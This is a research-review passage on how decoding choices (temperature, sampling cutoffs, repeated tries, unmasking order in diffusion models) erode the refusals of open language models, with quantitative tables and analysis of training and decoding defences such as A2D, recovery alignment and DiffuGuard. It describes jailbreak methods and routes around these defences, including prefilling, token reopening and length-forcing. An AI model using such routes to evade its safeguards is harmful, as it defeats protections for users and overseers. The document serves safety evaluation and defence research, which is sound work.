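*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, 2023) showed that changing decoding settings alone could weaken the refusals of safety-trained open models. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) still cites the study as evidence that varying settings such as temperature substantially raises the rate of harmful responses.

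The apparent size of the effect depends on how researchers count successful attacks. In a test based on Huang's, Li and colleagues ran each harmful request at several temperatures and counted the attack as successful if any run produced a harmful response. The resulting success rate is at least as high as the rate at any single temperature. It can rise because a new temperature makes a harmful response more likely, or simply because each extra run is another chance to get one. The difference matters because a provider can fix the temperature but can't easily stop people from repeating a request.

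The small open models that researchers have tested since lose few refusals when sampled once per request at a temperature of 1, and noticeably more at a temperature of 2. Repeating a request many times at an ordinary temperature can have a much larger effect than either of these settings.

### The arithmetic of temperature and repeated tries

Suppose the first token of a response can only refuse or comply, and the model gives compliance a probability $p$ at a temperature of 1. At temperature $T$ the probability becomes $p_T$, where

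$$\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T}$$

A 1 percent chance of compliance at a temperature of 1 rises to about 9 percent at a temperature of 2 and falls to 0.01 percent at 0.5. Greedy decoding reduces it to zero.

If each response is harmful with probability $p$ and the draws are independent, the probability of at least one harmful response in $N$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If $p$ is 1 percent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 tries is 63 percent. The table combines the two formulas for a model with a 1 percent chance of complying at temperature 1.

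| Temperature | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2 | 9% | 62% | over 99.9% |

One try at a temperature of 2 carries about the same risk as ten tries at a temperature of 1, so if a study reports only whether any run failed, readers can't separate the effect of a higher temperature from the effect of more tries.

A higher temperature pulls the chance of compliance towards 50 percent, so it can lower that chance as well as raise it. The average over many requests may therefore hardly change. For example, if two requests have 10 and 90 percent chances of compliance at a temperature of 1, their chances are about 1 and 99 percent at 0.5, and 25 and 75 percent at 2. The average is 50 percent at all three temperatures, but the expected share of requests that get at least one compliant answer in ten tries rises from 56 percent at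 0.5 to 97 percent at 2.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in responses to 100 harmful prompts. The average success rate for a single try stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual prompts varied much more as the temperature rose.

The tens of thousands of tokens in a real vocabulary change the result at high temperatures. Suppose a refusing opening has a probability of 0.98, a compliant one has 0.01, and 10,000 irrelevant tokens share the remaining 0.01. At a temperature of 2, the irrelevant tokens together receive about 90 percent, the refusal 9 percent and compliance just under 1 percent. Most of the output is then nonsense, and compliance is no more likely than before. If the program also samples from only the 20 most likely tokens (a top-k of 20), it discards almost all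 the irrelevant ones, and compliance rises to 9 percent.

A cutoff can also protect a refusal. With a top-p of 0.8, the program keeps only the refusal token if its probability is at least 0.8. In the two-option case, assuming the program applies the temperature before the cutoff, this rules out compliance at a temperature of 2 if its original probability was below about 6 percent. A result reported for "temperature 2" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the cutoffs.

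### More tries at the same temperature

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repeated sampling alone. They sent each of the 313 plain harmful requests in StrongREJECT to five safety-trained models, once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1.0. A judge scored every response from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful response.

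| Model | Greedy, one response | 10,000 responses at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Switching from greedy decoding to random sampling changes the temperature, but only repetition can explain why the share kept rising with more responses at temperature 1.0. Llama-3.1-8B initially failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but failed on more after 1,000 responses each.

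With 10,000 responses for each request, the judge also has 10,000 chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, those errors alone would put 63 percent of requests in the right-hand column, almost exactly Qwen2.5-7B's figure. The Olmo-3-7B result limits how often this could have happened. If the judge's errors fall evenly across requests, it wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of that model's responses, though it may have made more errors on the other models.

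Reading responses by hand suggests a smaller effect than automated judging does, but still a substantial one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-2-7B on 50 unaltered requests from AdvBench at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. With one response per request, none of the three automated judges found a failure. With 100 responses per request, the share of requests counted as failures was 100 percent using a rule that looks for refusal phrases, 80 percent using a trained classifier, and 50 percent using a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. One author's informal estimate from reading the responses was about 42 percent. Some responses that the phrase rule counted as failures were incoherent text containing a few words from the request.

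If every request had the same chance of failing, 42 percent after 100 tries would mean roughly 0.5 percent per try. A test with one response to each of the 50 requests would then find no failures about three times out of four, so the clean result in the one-response test is expected from a model with this weakness.

Two other studies also found that one or a few responses per prompt are too few to assess safety. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports harmful responses at every temperature tested and finds that three or fewer samples can miss the risk. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that models with similarly good scores on an ordinary benchmark could differ more clearly under repeated sampling.

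The simple formula for repeated tries can exaggerate, because some requests fail much more often than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the failure probability varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Under that assumption, the expected share of requests that fail at least once in $N$ tries is

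$$1-\frac{B(\alpha,\,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\,\beta)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 9.9$, the average failure rate is again 1 percent, but most requests almost never fail and a few fail often. After 100 tries the expected share is 22 percent instead of 63. Feng and colleagues found that the risk grows differently from model to model, and that it can rise quickly in models that look robust in standard tests.

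### One try at a higher temperature

Howard and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of how temperature alone affects refusals. They gave seven open models 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts and recorded which ones each model refused under greedy decoding. They then drew ten responses to every prompt at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, keeping each model's sampling cutoffs fixed, and had three judge models vote on whether each response was a refusal.

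The table gives the percentage of greedy refusals that the models lost. The one-try columns cover only prompts from WildJailbreak, and Howard and colleagues used plain requests from that collection, not the disguised ones that Li and colleagues used. The ten-try columns cover all three of their prompt sets, and a refusal counts as lost there if at least one of the ten responses was a coherent non-refusal.

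| Model | 1 try at 1.0 | 1 try at 2.0 | 10 tries at 1.0 | 10 tries at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.8 | 9.3 | 17.2 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.5 | 7.0 | 10.9 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.5 | 16.0 | 14.2 | 28.4 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 20.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 6.0 | 13.7 | 16.9 | 38.2 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2.7 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 7.9 | 3.2 | 15.6 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 multiplied the one-try losses by 1.6 to 3 for six of the models and by about 5 for Llama-3.1-8B. Going from one try to ten at a temperature of 1 multiplied the losses by roughly 2 to 3, allowing for the different prompt sets. The two effects are therefore similar in size here, and they add to each other.

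Lost refusals are concentrated in certain prompts, as Feng and colleagues' model assumes. At a temperature of 1, Qwen2.5-7B failed to refuse at least once in ten tries on 17 percent of prompts. If all its refusals were equally fragile, the rate at which it lost them on a single try would imply a figure above 40 percent.

These numbers overstate the loss of safety because some of the lost refusals were of harmless prompts. They also leave out requests that a model answers under greedy decoding but sometimes refuses under random sampling. Howard and colleagues' results for the harmful WildJailbreak prompts alone include changes in both directions. Between greedy decoding and a temperature of 2, refusal rates fell by only 1 to 3 points for five models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which went from 73.7 to 71.9 percent. They fell further for Gemma-4-E4B, from 85.0 to 78.6 percent, and Qwen3.8-27B,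 from 88.3 to 78.7 percent. Up to 7 percent of Qwen3.8-27B's responses to these prompts were nonsense, which counts as a failure to refuse and explains part of its drop.

Temperature changed the wording of refusals more than their number. Under greedy decoding, 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 refusals of harmful JailbreakBench prompts began with the same apology. Howard and colleagues also classified the model's sampled responses to the harmful prompts it had refused under greedy decoding. The share that began with a known refusal phrase fell from 72.5 percent at a temperature of 1 to 47.3 percent at 2. Coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3 to 6.2 percent, and degenerate or unclassifiable responses from 0.1 to 1.2 percent. A judge that detects only stock openings would have measured a 25-point drop in refusals, almost entirely because the refusals were worded differently.

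The cutoffs mattered as much as expected from the arithmetic. With Llama-3.1-8B's default top-p cutoff of 0.9, a detector flagged 70.5 percent of the model's responses as degenerate at a temperature of 1.5 and nearly all of them at 2.0. Howard and colleagues had to replace it with p-less sampling, a cutoff that adapts to how spread out the probabilities are. A deployer who raises only this model's temperature will mostly get nonsense, but also installing a better cutoff produces readable text and the weaker refusals in the table.

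Sampling settings may weaken refusals of disguised harmful requests more than refusals of plain ones. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) varied the sampling settings of two reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that had received extra safety training. Temperature had a larger effect than top-p or top-k. On WildJailbreak, the attack success rate rose markedly once the temperature passed 0.8, which is within the range many deployers use.

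### How often the label changes

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model gives different verdicts on the same request. He sent 876 plain harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench to four models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each temperature, without cutoffs or a system prompt (a deployer's standing instructions, placed before the user's request). A judge model labeled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A prompt "flips" if its responses don't all receive the same label.

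Over all 20 settings, 18.4 percent of prompts flipped for Gemma-3-12B and between 26 and 28 percent for the other three models. The table gives the percentage that flipped across the five seeds at each temperature.

| Temperature | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.7 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 11.3 |
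| 1.0 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 | 12.6 |

Many flips are only between refusal and partial compliance, so a flip is not necessarily a failure. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average flip rate over all settings fell from 24.9 to 11.4 percent. Stability also varied by subject. Nearly 90 percent of requests for copyrighted text got unstable verdicts, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm did, presumably because safety training is clearer about self-harm than about quoting copyrighted text.

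Full compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1.0, at 3.0 percent. Larsen's other figures imply an average of about 6 percent across all temperatures. This result fits least well with the idea that higher temperatures weaken refusals. Larsen suggests that some responses at 1.0 were too incoherent to answer the request, which is plausible when sampling without cutoffs. Another possible explanation is that higher temperatures pull the odds of complying and refusing towards an even split. Where compliance is the most probable answer, greedy decoding always complies, but random sampling sometimes refuses. This could have happened here, because models fully complied with nearly half of the copyright requests.

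Some of the instability comes from rounding in the hardware rather than from the temperature or the seed. Greedy decoding ignores the seed, so the flip rates in the first row should be zero. But graphics processors round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work, and a small difference can change which token ranks highest. Llama-3.1-8B produced identical text in all five greedy runs for 73.4 percent of prompts, but Qwen2.5-7B did so for only 17.6 percent.

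The judge, which ran at a temperature of 1.0, sometimes gave identical responses different labels. This happened for 1 of 643 Llama-3.1-8B prompts and 9 of 154 Qwen2.5-7B prompts. Inconsistent judging therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen2.5-7B's 81 greedy flips, and would account for about 51 if the same rate held for all 876 prompts. The judge was rarely inconsistent on Llama-3.1-8B, so most of that model's rise from 5.1 to 23.6 percent probably reflects changes in the responses. Larsen couldn't run this check on the other two models.

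His data also show that repeating a request can sometimes succeed within a few tries. Of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, 454 produced full compliance in at least one of the 20 runs. For half of those, someone repeating the request would need two tries or fewer on average.

### Five temperatures in a diffusion model

Li and colleagues ran a test based on Huang's, using LLaDA and Dream. They reworked each AdvBench request with the PAD attack, then generated responses at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1. The table compares the share of requests with at least one harmful response to the attack success rate in their main tests, which used one response per request at a temperature of 0.5. The defended versions have both DiffuGuard, which alters the decoder, and a system prompt that reminds the model to refuse harmful requests.

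| Model | One response at 0.5 | Any of five temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 93.65% | 98.85% |
| LLaDA, defended | 24.42% | 35.96% |
| Dream | 99.23% | 100% |
| Dream, defended | 37.31% | 40.38% |

The undefended models were already so close to 100 percent that their rates had little room to rise. The substantial rise of 11.5 points for defended LLaDA could come from the temperatures or from the four extra tries. Sampling five responses at temperature 0.5 would have separated the two, but Li and colleagues don't report that comparison. If the five runs had been independent, with the same 24.42 percent chance of failure for every request, the defense would have failed at least once on about 75 percent of requests. The actual rate of 36 percent means the defense tended to fail or hold on the same requests at every temperature.

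The system prompt made a much larger difference than the temperatures. Without DiffuGuard, adding the reminder to LLaDA's system prompt cut the attack success rate from 93.65 to 30.58 percent. Anyone who runs an open model can leave out the reminder as easily as change the temperature. If a test changes both at once, its result can't be attributed to the decoding settings.

### Do the results carry over to larger models?

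Nearly all of these measurements come from models with at most 14 billion parameters. The exception, Qwen3.8-27B, lost more refusals at a temperature of 2 than the smaller Qwen models did. Its size may not be the reason, because it also belongs to a newer generation and ran with a looser top-p (0.95 instead of 0.8), which lets more improbable tokens be sampled. Size alone doesn't predict the effect in this range. Among the three Gemma 4 models, the largest lost the fewest refusals, but the middle one lost more than the smallest.

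Two 2026 studies that include larger models tested each model at only one setting. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested a range of open models, some with 80 billion parameters, at their default settings. The default temperature is 0.6 for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and 1.1 for Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, so a difference between two models' results could be partly due to temperature. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested 15 models and used greedy decoding for closed models that had no recommended setting. Greedy decoding hides the low-probability failures that sampling can expose, because it always returns a refusal when a compliant opening has only a 1 percent chance.

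Reasoning models may also behave differently. Howard and colleagues switched reasoning off in every model that offered it. A model that reasons first may write hundreds of tokens before its answer, and temperature affects the sampling of every one. This could give the model more chances to identify a request as harmful, or more chances to generate a justification for answering it.

Temperature matters less to outside attackers of the largest hosted models, because most of the big providers no longer let users change it. Attackers can still repeat a request, since the model samples a new response each time. The chance of failure per try may be far lower than in the models above, but there are far more tries. Angell and colleagues calculate that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response would produce one a day, on average, if it answered a million requests a day.

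## Can training make refusals independent of the schedule?

Developers of open models can't control the decoding program, but they can train a model on the situations that unusual schedules create. For left-to-right models, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues proposed collecting safety-training examples under many sampling settings instead of one. Training on these examples made their own attack less successful but fell well short of stopping it. The examples also cover only the settings that someone thought to try.

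Two methods train diffusion language models on partly filled responses. If the model refused from every such response, the order in which it was filled wouldn't matter. Jeung and colleagues' A2D (any-order, any-step defense) trains the model to stop wherever harmful text appears. *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* (Yamabe and Sakuma, 2025) trains it to turn a response that has started harmfully into a safe one. Both methods make refusals much stronger. But attacks on A2D still succeed more often in some orders than in others, and neither group tested different temperatures, fewer steps or reopening.

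### Stopping at any position

A2D keeps the ordinary training procedure of a diffusion model and changes only the correct answers:

1. The program picks a request and a response. The harmful set pairs harmful requests with harmful responses. The retain set contains safe responses to both harmless and harmful requests.
2. It masks tokens of the response at a random rate $\lambda$.
3. If the response is harmful, the correct prediction at every masked position is the end-of-text token. Otherwise it is the original token.
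4. The program adjusts the weights to make the correct predictions more probable.

The loss is the usual one with new targets $y_i^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i\,\text{masked}} \log q_\theta(y_i^* \mid x, y_\lambda)\right]$$

where $x$ is the request and $y_\lambda$ the partly masked response. If telling strangers where a friend lives counted as harmful, and the program masked both place names in "In Paris, France", the correct prediction for each would be the end-of-text token.

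The retain set keeps the model from learning to stop everywhere. It also includes written refusals, so the model learns that when it starts from a blank response to a harmful request, it can either write a refusal or output nothing.

Random masking covers many orders because every order passes through partial texts, and any partial version of a training response can come up. When $\lambda$ is uniform, a response of $L$ tokens is equally likely to have any number of masks from 0 to $L$, and a particular pattern with $k$ masks has probability

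$$\int_0^1 \lambda^k (1-\lambda)^{L-k}\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{(L+1)\binom{L}{k}}$$

With four tokens, each pattern with two masks comes up on average once in 30 draws, so training soon covers them all. With 128 tokens, there are about $2.4 \times 10^{37}$ ways to mask half the response, and almost all of them scatter the masks. Halfway through strict left-to-right decoding, however, the first half is always filled and the second half is always masked. The network has to generalize to that case from scattered masks.

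### What A2D achieved

Jeung and colleagues added A2D to LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream, which their developers had already trained. They report a training set of 30,000 examples in one place and 3,021 in another. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over plain harmful requests, PAIR, ReNeLLM, prefills and DIJA, all decoded in confidence order.

| Added training | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream |
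|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 58.4 | 40.2 |
| Safe examples only | 59.3 | 60.1 | 59.2 |
| Written refusals | 51.5 | 49.6 | 36.4 |
| Pairs of better and worse responses | 21.6 | 48.6 | 22.7 |
| A2D | 6.8 | 9.1 | 2.8 |

Random masking alone doesn't make refusals robust. The most useful comparison is the model trained on written refusals. Its training also used random masks, but only on refusals, so it never included partly written harmful responses. On LLaDA, prefills still succeeded 65.8 percent of the time and DIJA 79.6 percent, compared with 1.9 and 1.3 percent under A2D.

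The training's effect doesn't depend on the end-of-text token either. Jeung and colleagues repeated the training with three other targets, an unused symbol, the word "the" and the word "claim", and DIJA succeeded in 1.9 to 3.1 percent of cases. The choice of token mattered more for general ability. LLaDA scored 63.2 percent on MMLU with the end-of-text token, 60.5 with the unused symbol and about 55 with each of the two words. The end-of-text token probably did best because the model already uses it to fill up short responses.

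In a harder test, Jeung and colleagues supplied a harmful response with one sentence missing. A2D kept the success rate near zero on all three models, while every other version of Dream filled in the sentence more than 60 percent of the time. When they repeated their comparison with the base model, A2D's effect stayed strong late in the response in all three orders they examined.

They also tried a simple version on left-to-right models, training them to end the response after a harmful beginning. Prefills had succeeded almost half the time on both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and stopped working completely after the training. The success rate of PAIR, which disguises the request, hardly changed on Qwen (from 11.9 to 11.3 percent) and fell from 42.5 to 29.4 percent on Llama. The method seems to work best when the harmful text is already visible.

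### Does the order still matter?

Jeung and colleagues attacked the A2D-trained models in the same five orders as the undefended ones. DIJA succeeded in at most 3.8 percent of cases in any order. The table gives the other two attacks' success rates in percent.

| Model and attack | Left to right | Right to left | Confidence | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, PAIR | 22.5 | 8.8 | 12.5 | 9.4 | 18.1 |
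| LLaDA, ReNeLLM | 18.8 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 10.6 |
| LLaDA-1.5, PAIR | 18.8 | 8.1 | 11.3 | 13.1 | 15.6 |
| LLaDA-1.5, ReNeLLM | 20.6 | 11.9 | 21.3 | 9.4 | 8.1 |
| Dream, PAIR | 4.4 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Dream, ReNeLLM | 7.5 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 6.9 | 1.3 |

Both LLaDA models are far safer with A2D under the worst decoding order than without it under the best. PAIR succeeded against undefended LLaDA at least 71.3 percent of the time.

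The remaining spread is larger than chance would explain. With 160 requests per order, PAIR beat A2D-trained LLaDA 36 times from left to right and 14 times from right to left, a gap of 3.4 standard errors. Picking the highest and lowest of five results exaggerates a gap, so it is fairer to test all five together. If $k_j$ is the number of successes in order $j$, $\bar{k}$ their average and $\bar{p}$ the overall success rate, then

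$$\chi^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{5} \frac{(k_j - \bar{k})^2}{\bar{k}(1-\bar{p})} = 18.4$$

Chance alone would produce a value that high about one time in 1,000. The spread for ReNeLLM on LLaDA-1.5 is even less likely to arise by chance, while the one for PAIR on LLaDA-1.5 is borderline. For PAIR on undefended LLaDA, the same statistic is only 1.8, and chance alone would produce a higher value about three times in four.

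So A2D made LLaDA's refusals stronger in every order but more dependent on the order. Going from the safest order to the most dangerous one multiplied the odds of a successful PAIR attack by 1.3 in the original model and by 3 in the trained one. In the main results, PAIR succeeded against A2D-trained LLaDA 12.3 percent of the time, but a deployer who sets a block length of 1 gets left-to-right order, where the rate is probably nearer 22.5 percent.

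The low right-to-left rates may be partly an artefact, as they were for undefended Dream. Under A2D, a refusal consists of end-of-text tokens, so it looks the same as a run that fails to produce any text. Testing harmless requests in right-to-left order would distinguish the two, but Jeung and colleagues report no such test.

Their own account of what the network learns suggests why order matters for some attacks and not others. They describe the network as an implicit classifier. If it gives the text so far a probability $h$ of being harmful, and would otherwise predict a word $w$ with probability $g(w)$, then approximately

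$$p(\text{end of text}) = h, \qquad p(w) = (1-h)\,g(w)$$

When $h$ is above 0.5, the end-of-text token is more likely than any word at every position, so greedy decoding stops regardless of the order in which positions are filled. Suppose the request is well disguised and $h$ is 0.4. At a position where one word is easy to predict, with $g(w) = 0.9$, that word has probability 0.54 and greedy decoding picks it. At a position where the best word has only $g(w) = 0.3$, that word has probability 0.18, so greedy decoding picks the end-of-text token, which has probability 0.40. Whether the response stops or continues then depends on which position the program fills first.

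This fits the results. DIJA surrounds the gaps with openly harmful text, which should push $h$ close to 1, and its rates hardly vary with the order. PAIR and ReNeLLM disguise the request, and their rates do vary.

### The cost in ability and over-refusal

A2D does little harm to the models' general ability. The largest drop in any category was 2.1 points, in LLaDA-1.5's average on mathematics and science questions. Coding scores rose by 2.4 points for LLaDA and 3.6 for LLaDA-1.5, and stayed the same for Dream. Each training step takes as much computation as a step of ordinary fine-tuning, and a third as much as a step of training on pairs of better and worse responses.

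A model that stops easily might also refuse harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, the A2D-trained models refused none. On the 70 longest prompts of a similar kind from OR-Bench, compliance after A2D training fell from 55.7 to 47.1 percent for LLaDA, rose from 45.7 to 54.3 percent for LLaDA-1.5, and fell from 14.3 to 12.9 percent for Dream. With so few prompts, none of these changes is clearly more than chance. Dream refused most of these prompts even before A2D, so its low attack success rates come from a model that was already overcautious.

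### Recovering from a harmful start

Yamabe and Sakuma measured how few compliant tokens it takes to overcome a refusal. For each of 100 requests from JailbreakBench, they fixed randomly placed tokens from a harmful response and let the model fill in the rest. They call this weakness the priming vulnerability. With 128 positions, fixing about four tokens made LLaDA's finished response harmful 44 percent of the time, as judged by GPT-4o.

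Ordinary safety training always starts from a blank response. A model that has learned to refuse from that state rarely produces a compliant token during training, so it receives little training on how to continue after one.

Yamabe and Sakuma's remedy, recovery alignment, starts generation from partial harmful responses during training. The program takes a harmful response, keeps about $t$ of its tokens at random positions, and masks the rest. The model completes the text, and a separate reward model scores the result for safety and usefulness. Training maximizes the expected reward:

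$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(x, y)\right], \qquad y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the partial harmful response and $y$ the completed one. The number of harmful tokens rises steadily over the 2,500 training steps, so the model learns easy recoveries before hard ones. Holding the number constant worked worse. When Yamabe and Sakuma let it rise too far, the model began to earn reward with meaningless text.

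The table gives attack success rates for LLaDA in percent. The "blank start" model had the same reward training but never started from harmful tokens.

| Harmful tokens in place (about) | Original | MOSA | Blank start | Recovery alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 17.3 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 68.7 | 46.0 | 49.0 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 88.7 | 79.7 | 76.7 | 8.3 |
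| 32 | 96.7 | 94.7 | 92.3 | 50.7 |

The comparison with the blank-start model isolates the effect of training on harmful partial texts. This comparison and A2D's advantage over training on written refusals both support the conclusion that the partial texts in the training data matter more than the training method.

Xie and colleagues designed MOSA around left-to-right generation, but Yamabe and Sakuma probably tested it with a different generation order, since the decoder they describe remasks at random. MOSA still refused plain requests and reduced PAIR's success rate from 44.3 to 27.3 percent. But the blank-start model did about as well, at 26.3 percent, so aiming the training at the middle of the response gave no visible advantage here.

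Recovery alignment reduced PAIR's success rate to 10.0 percent. It was less effective against DIJA, whose success rate fell from 92.0 to 35.7 percent, and ReNeLLM, whose rate fell from 92.7 to 72.3 percent. A2D's rates for these attacks are much lower, but the two groups used different requests, judges and attack settings. A2D also has an easier task, because a model can still stop when a quarter of its response is already harmful, but it may not be able to turn that response into a coherent, safe one.

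The third model in the study, MMaDA, shows how much recovery alignment depends on the model it starts from. MMaDA originally complied with 79.7 percent of plain harmful requests. Recovery alignment cut that to 3.3 percent, but with about 16 harmful tokens in place the rate was 34.3 percent, four times LLaDA's rate.

LLaDA's average score on 11 benchmarks changed little, from 52.2 to 52.6 percent. Its score on the HumanEval programming problems fell from 22.0 to 17.1 percent, a drop of about eight problems that may be due to chance. A gain on questions about common misconceptions offset this drop in the average. Training took about 16 hours on four GPUs. Yamabe and Sakuma added harmless requests to the training data because the model otherwise refused too much, but they don't report the final model's score on an over-refusal benchmark.

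### What "any order" covers

A2D's training supports the claim that the model tends to stop when it sees a partial text like those in its training data. A new decoding order is therefore safe to the extent that it produces such texts. This is a narrower claim than A2D's name implies, which is safety in any order and at any step. The table shows which settings each group varied when testing refusals.

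| Setting | A2D | Recovery alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Unmasking order | Five orders | Not varied |
| Response length | Varied, with PAIR | 32 to 512 positions |
| Temperature | Not varied | Not varied |
| Tokens per step | Not varied | Not varied |
| Reopening | Not tested | Not tested |

A2D kept PAIR's success rate low at every length tested. Recovery alignment protected short responses less well, since the same number of harmful tokens makes up a larger share of a short response. Yamabe and Sakuma also found that the original models gave more harmful responses at 512 positions, even when no harmful tokens were inserted. They suggest that a long blank response makes a refusal less likely because refusals are usually short.

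Recovery alignment used a single schedule in training: random order, one token per step, 128 positions and a temperature of 0.7. Random order produces varied partial texts, so the recovery may well carry over to other orders, but Yamabe and Sakuma didn't test this.

Temperature could weaken A2D even if the network's predictions were perfect. If $h$ is 0.8 and 20 words share the remaining probability equally, greedy decoding always stops, but sampling draws the end-of-text token 80 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and only 31 percent at a temperature of 2. One missed stop need not lead to a harmful response, because the word drawn instead may raise $h$ and trigger a stop at the next position. Testing would be needed to find how often missed stops do lead to harmful responses.

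Committing several tokens per step removes some of those second chances. If $h$ is 0.4 and four positions have easily predicted words, the program can commit all four before the network receives any of them as input. Parallel decoding can also produce texts that mix an apology with instructions. Neither method trains on such mixtures directly, because each partial text used in training comes from a single response.

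A2D's training has a similar gap even with one token per step. In the harmful set, the end-of-text token is always the target and never replaces a word in the partial text. Once the decoding program commits one in the middle of a harmful response, the network is working from a kind of input it wasn't trained on. The near-zero DIJA rates suggest that this does little harm in the orders tested. Jeung and colleagues also tried prompts that demanded a long answer or told the model not to end the text, and ReNeLLM became less successful. They didn't test decoding programs that enforce a minimum length by ruling out early end-of-text tokens, which would interfere directly with A2D's refusals.

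The clearest evidence of a problem involves reopening committed tokens, although that evidence is from a deliberate attack. When Singh reopened tokens and inserted compliant text, an A2D-trained LLaDA gave harmful responses to 89.9 percent of 159 requests, compared with 76.1 percent for the undefended model. He attributes the increase to A2D's silent refusals because, unlike written refusals, they leave no words later in the response that conflict with the inserted text. He doesn't report how the A2D-trained model behaves when a decoder reopens tokens without inserting text, as an ordinary decoder with this ability would.

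## What if the safeguard is itself a decoding rule?

A decoding rule can also preserve a refusal that another rule would discard. Several research groups have built safeguards that change only the program that picks tokens, not the model's weights. These safeguards need little or no training, but they protect a model only while that program is running. Most also have settings counted in steps, positions or blocks, so a new schedule can weaken them even if they stay on.

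### Fading noise and a repaired first block

DiffuGuard, the defence that Li and colleagues built, has two parts. The first follows from their view that confidence-based selection discards refusals. Completely random selection made LLaDA somewhat safer but cost it almost 11 points on GSM8K, so they add randomness mainly at the start of a run, where early tokens have the most influence. At step $n$ of $N$, a masked position whose candidate token has probability $p$ gets the score

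$$(1-\alpha_n)\,p + \alpha_n R, \qquad \alpha_n = \alpha_0\left(1 - \frac{n-1}{N-1}\right)$$

where $R$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The program commits the positions with the highest scores. The starting value $\alpha_0$ is 0.3 for LLaDA and 0.7 for Dream.

In the earlier example, the usual rule always keeps "Here" (0.70) over "sorry" (0.60). With $\alpha_0$ at 0.3, "sorry" wins 29 percent of the time at the first step, 9 percent halfway through, and never at the last step.

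Letting the noise fade preserves more accuracy than keeping it fixed, with no visible loss of safety. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.3, LLaDA's attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 21.00 percent and its GSM8K accuracy was 67.55 percent. With fading noise, the attack success rate was the same and accuracy rose to 71.65 percent, compared with 74.68 percent with no noise. Raising $\alpha_0$ to 0.9 cut the attack success rate to 13.35 percent. That is well below the 20.65 percent for fully random selection, and it isn't obvious why partial randomness should be safer than full randomness.

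The second part, audit and repair, targets attacks such as PAD and DIJA, which attach a partly masked template to a harmful request. The program runs the network once on the bare request and once on the full prompt, averages the internal activations in each case, and compares the two averages $h$ and $h'$:

$$\text{divergence} = 1 - \frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}$$

If the divergence is at least 0.1, the program treats the prompt as an attack. Once the first block is complete, it reopens a random 90 percent of the positions and refills them in eight extra steps, banning each old token from its old position.

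The audit therefore evaluates only the prompt, not the response. If the model had refused despite the attack, the published algorithm would still discard most of that refusal. The program also requires the bare request to be separated from the rest of the prompt. This is feasible for PAD and DIJA, but a disguised request has no separable part, and removing the audit made no difference against WildJailbreak or AutoDAN.

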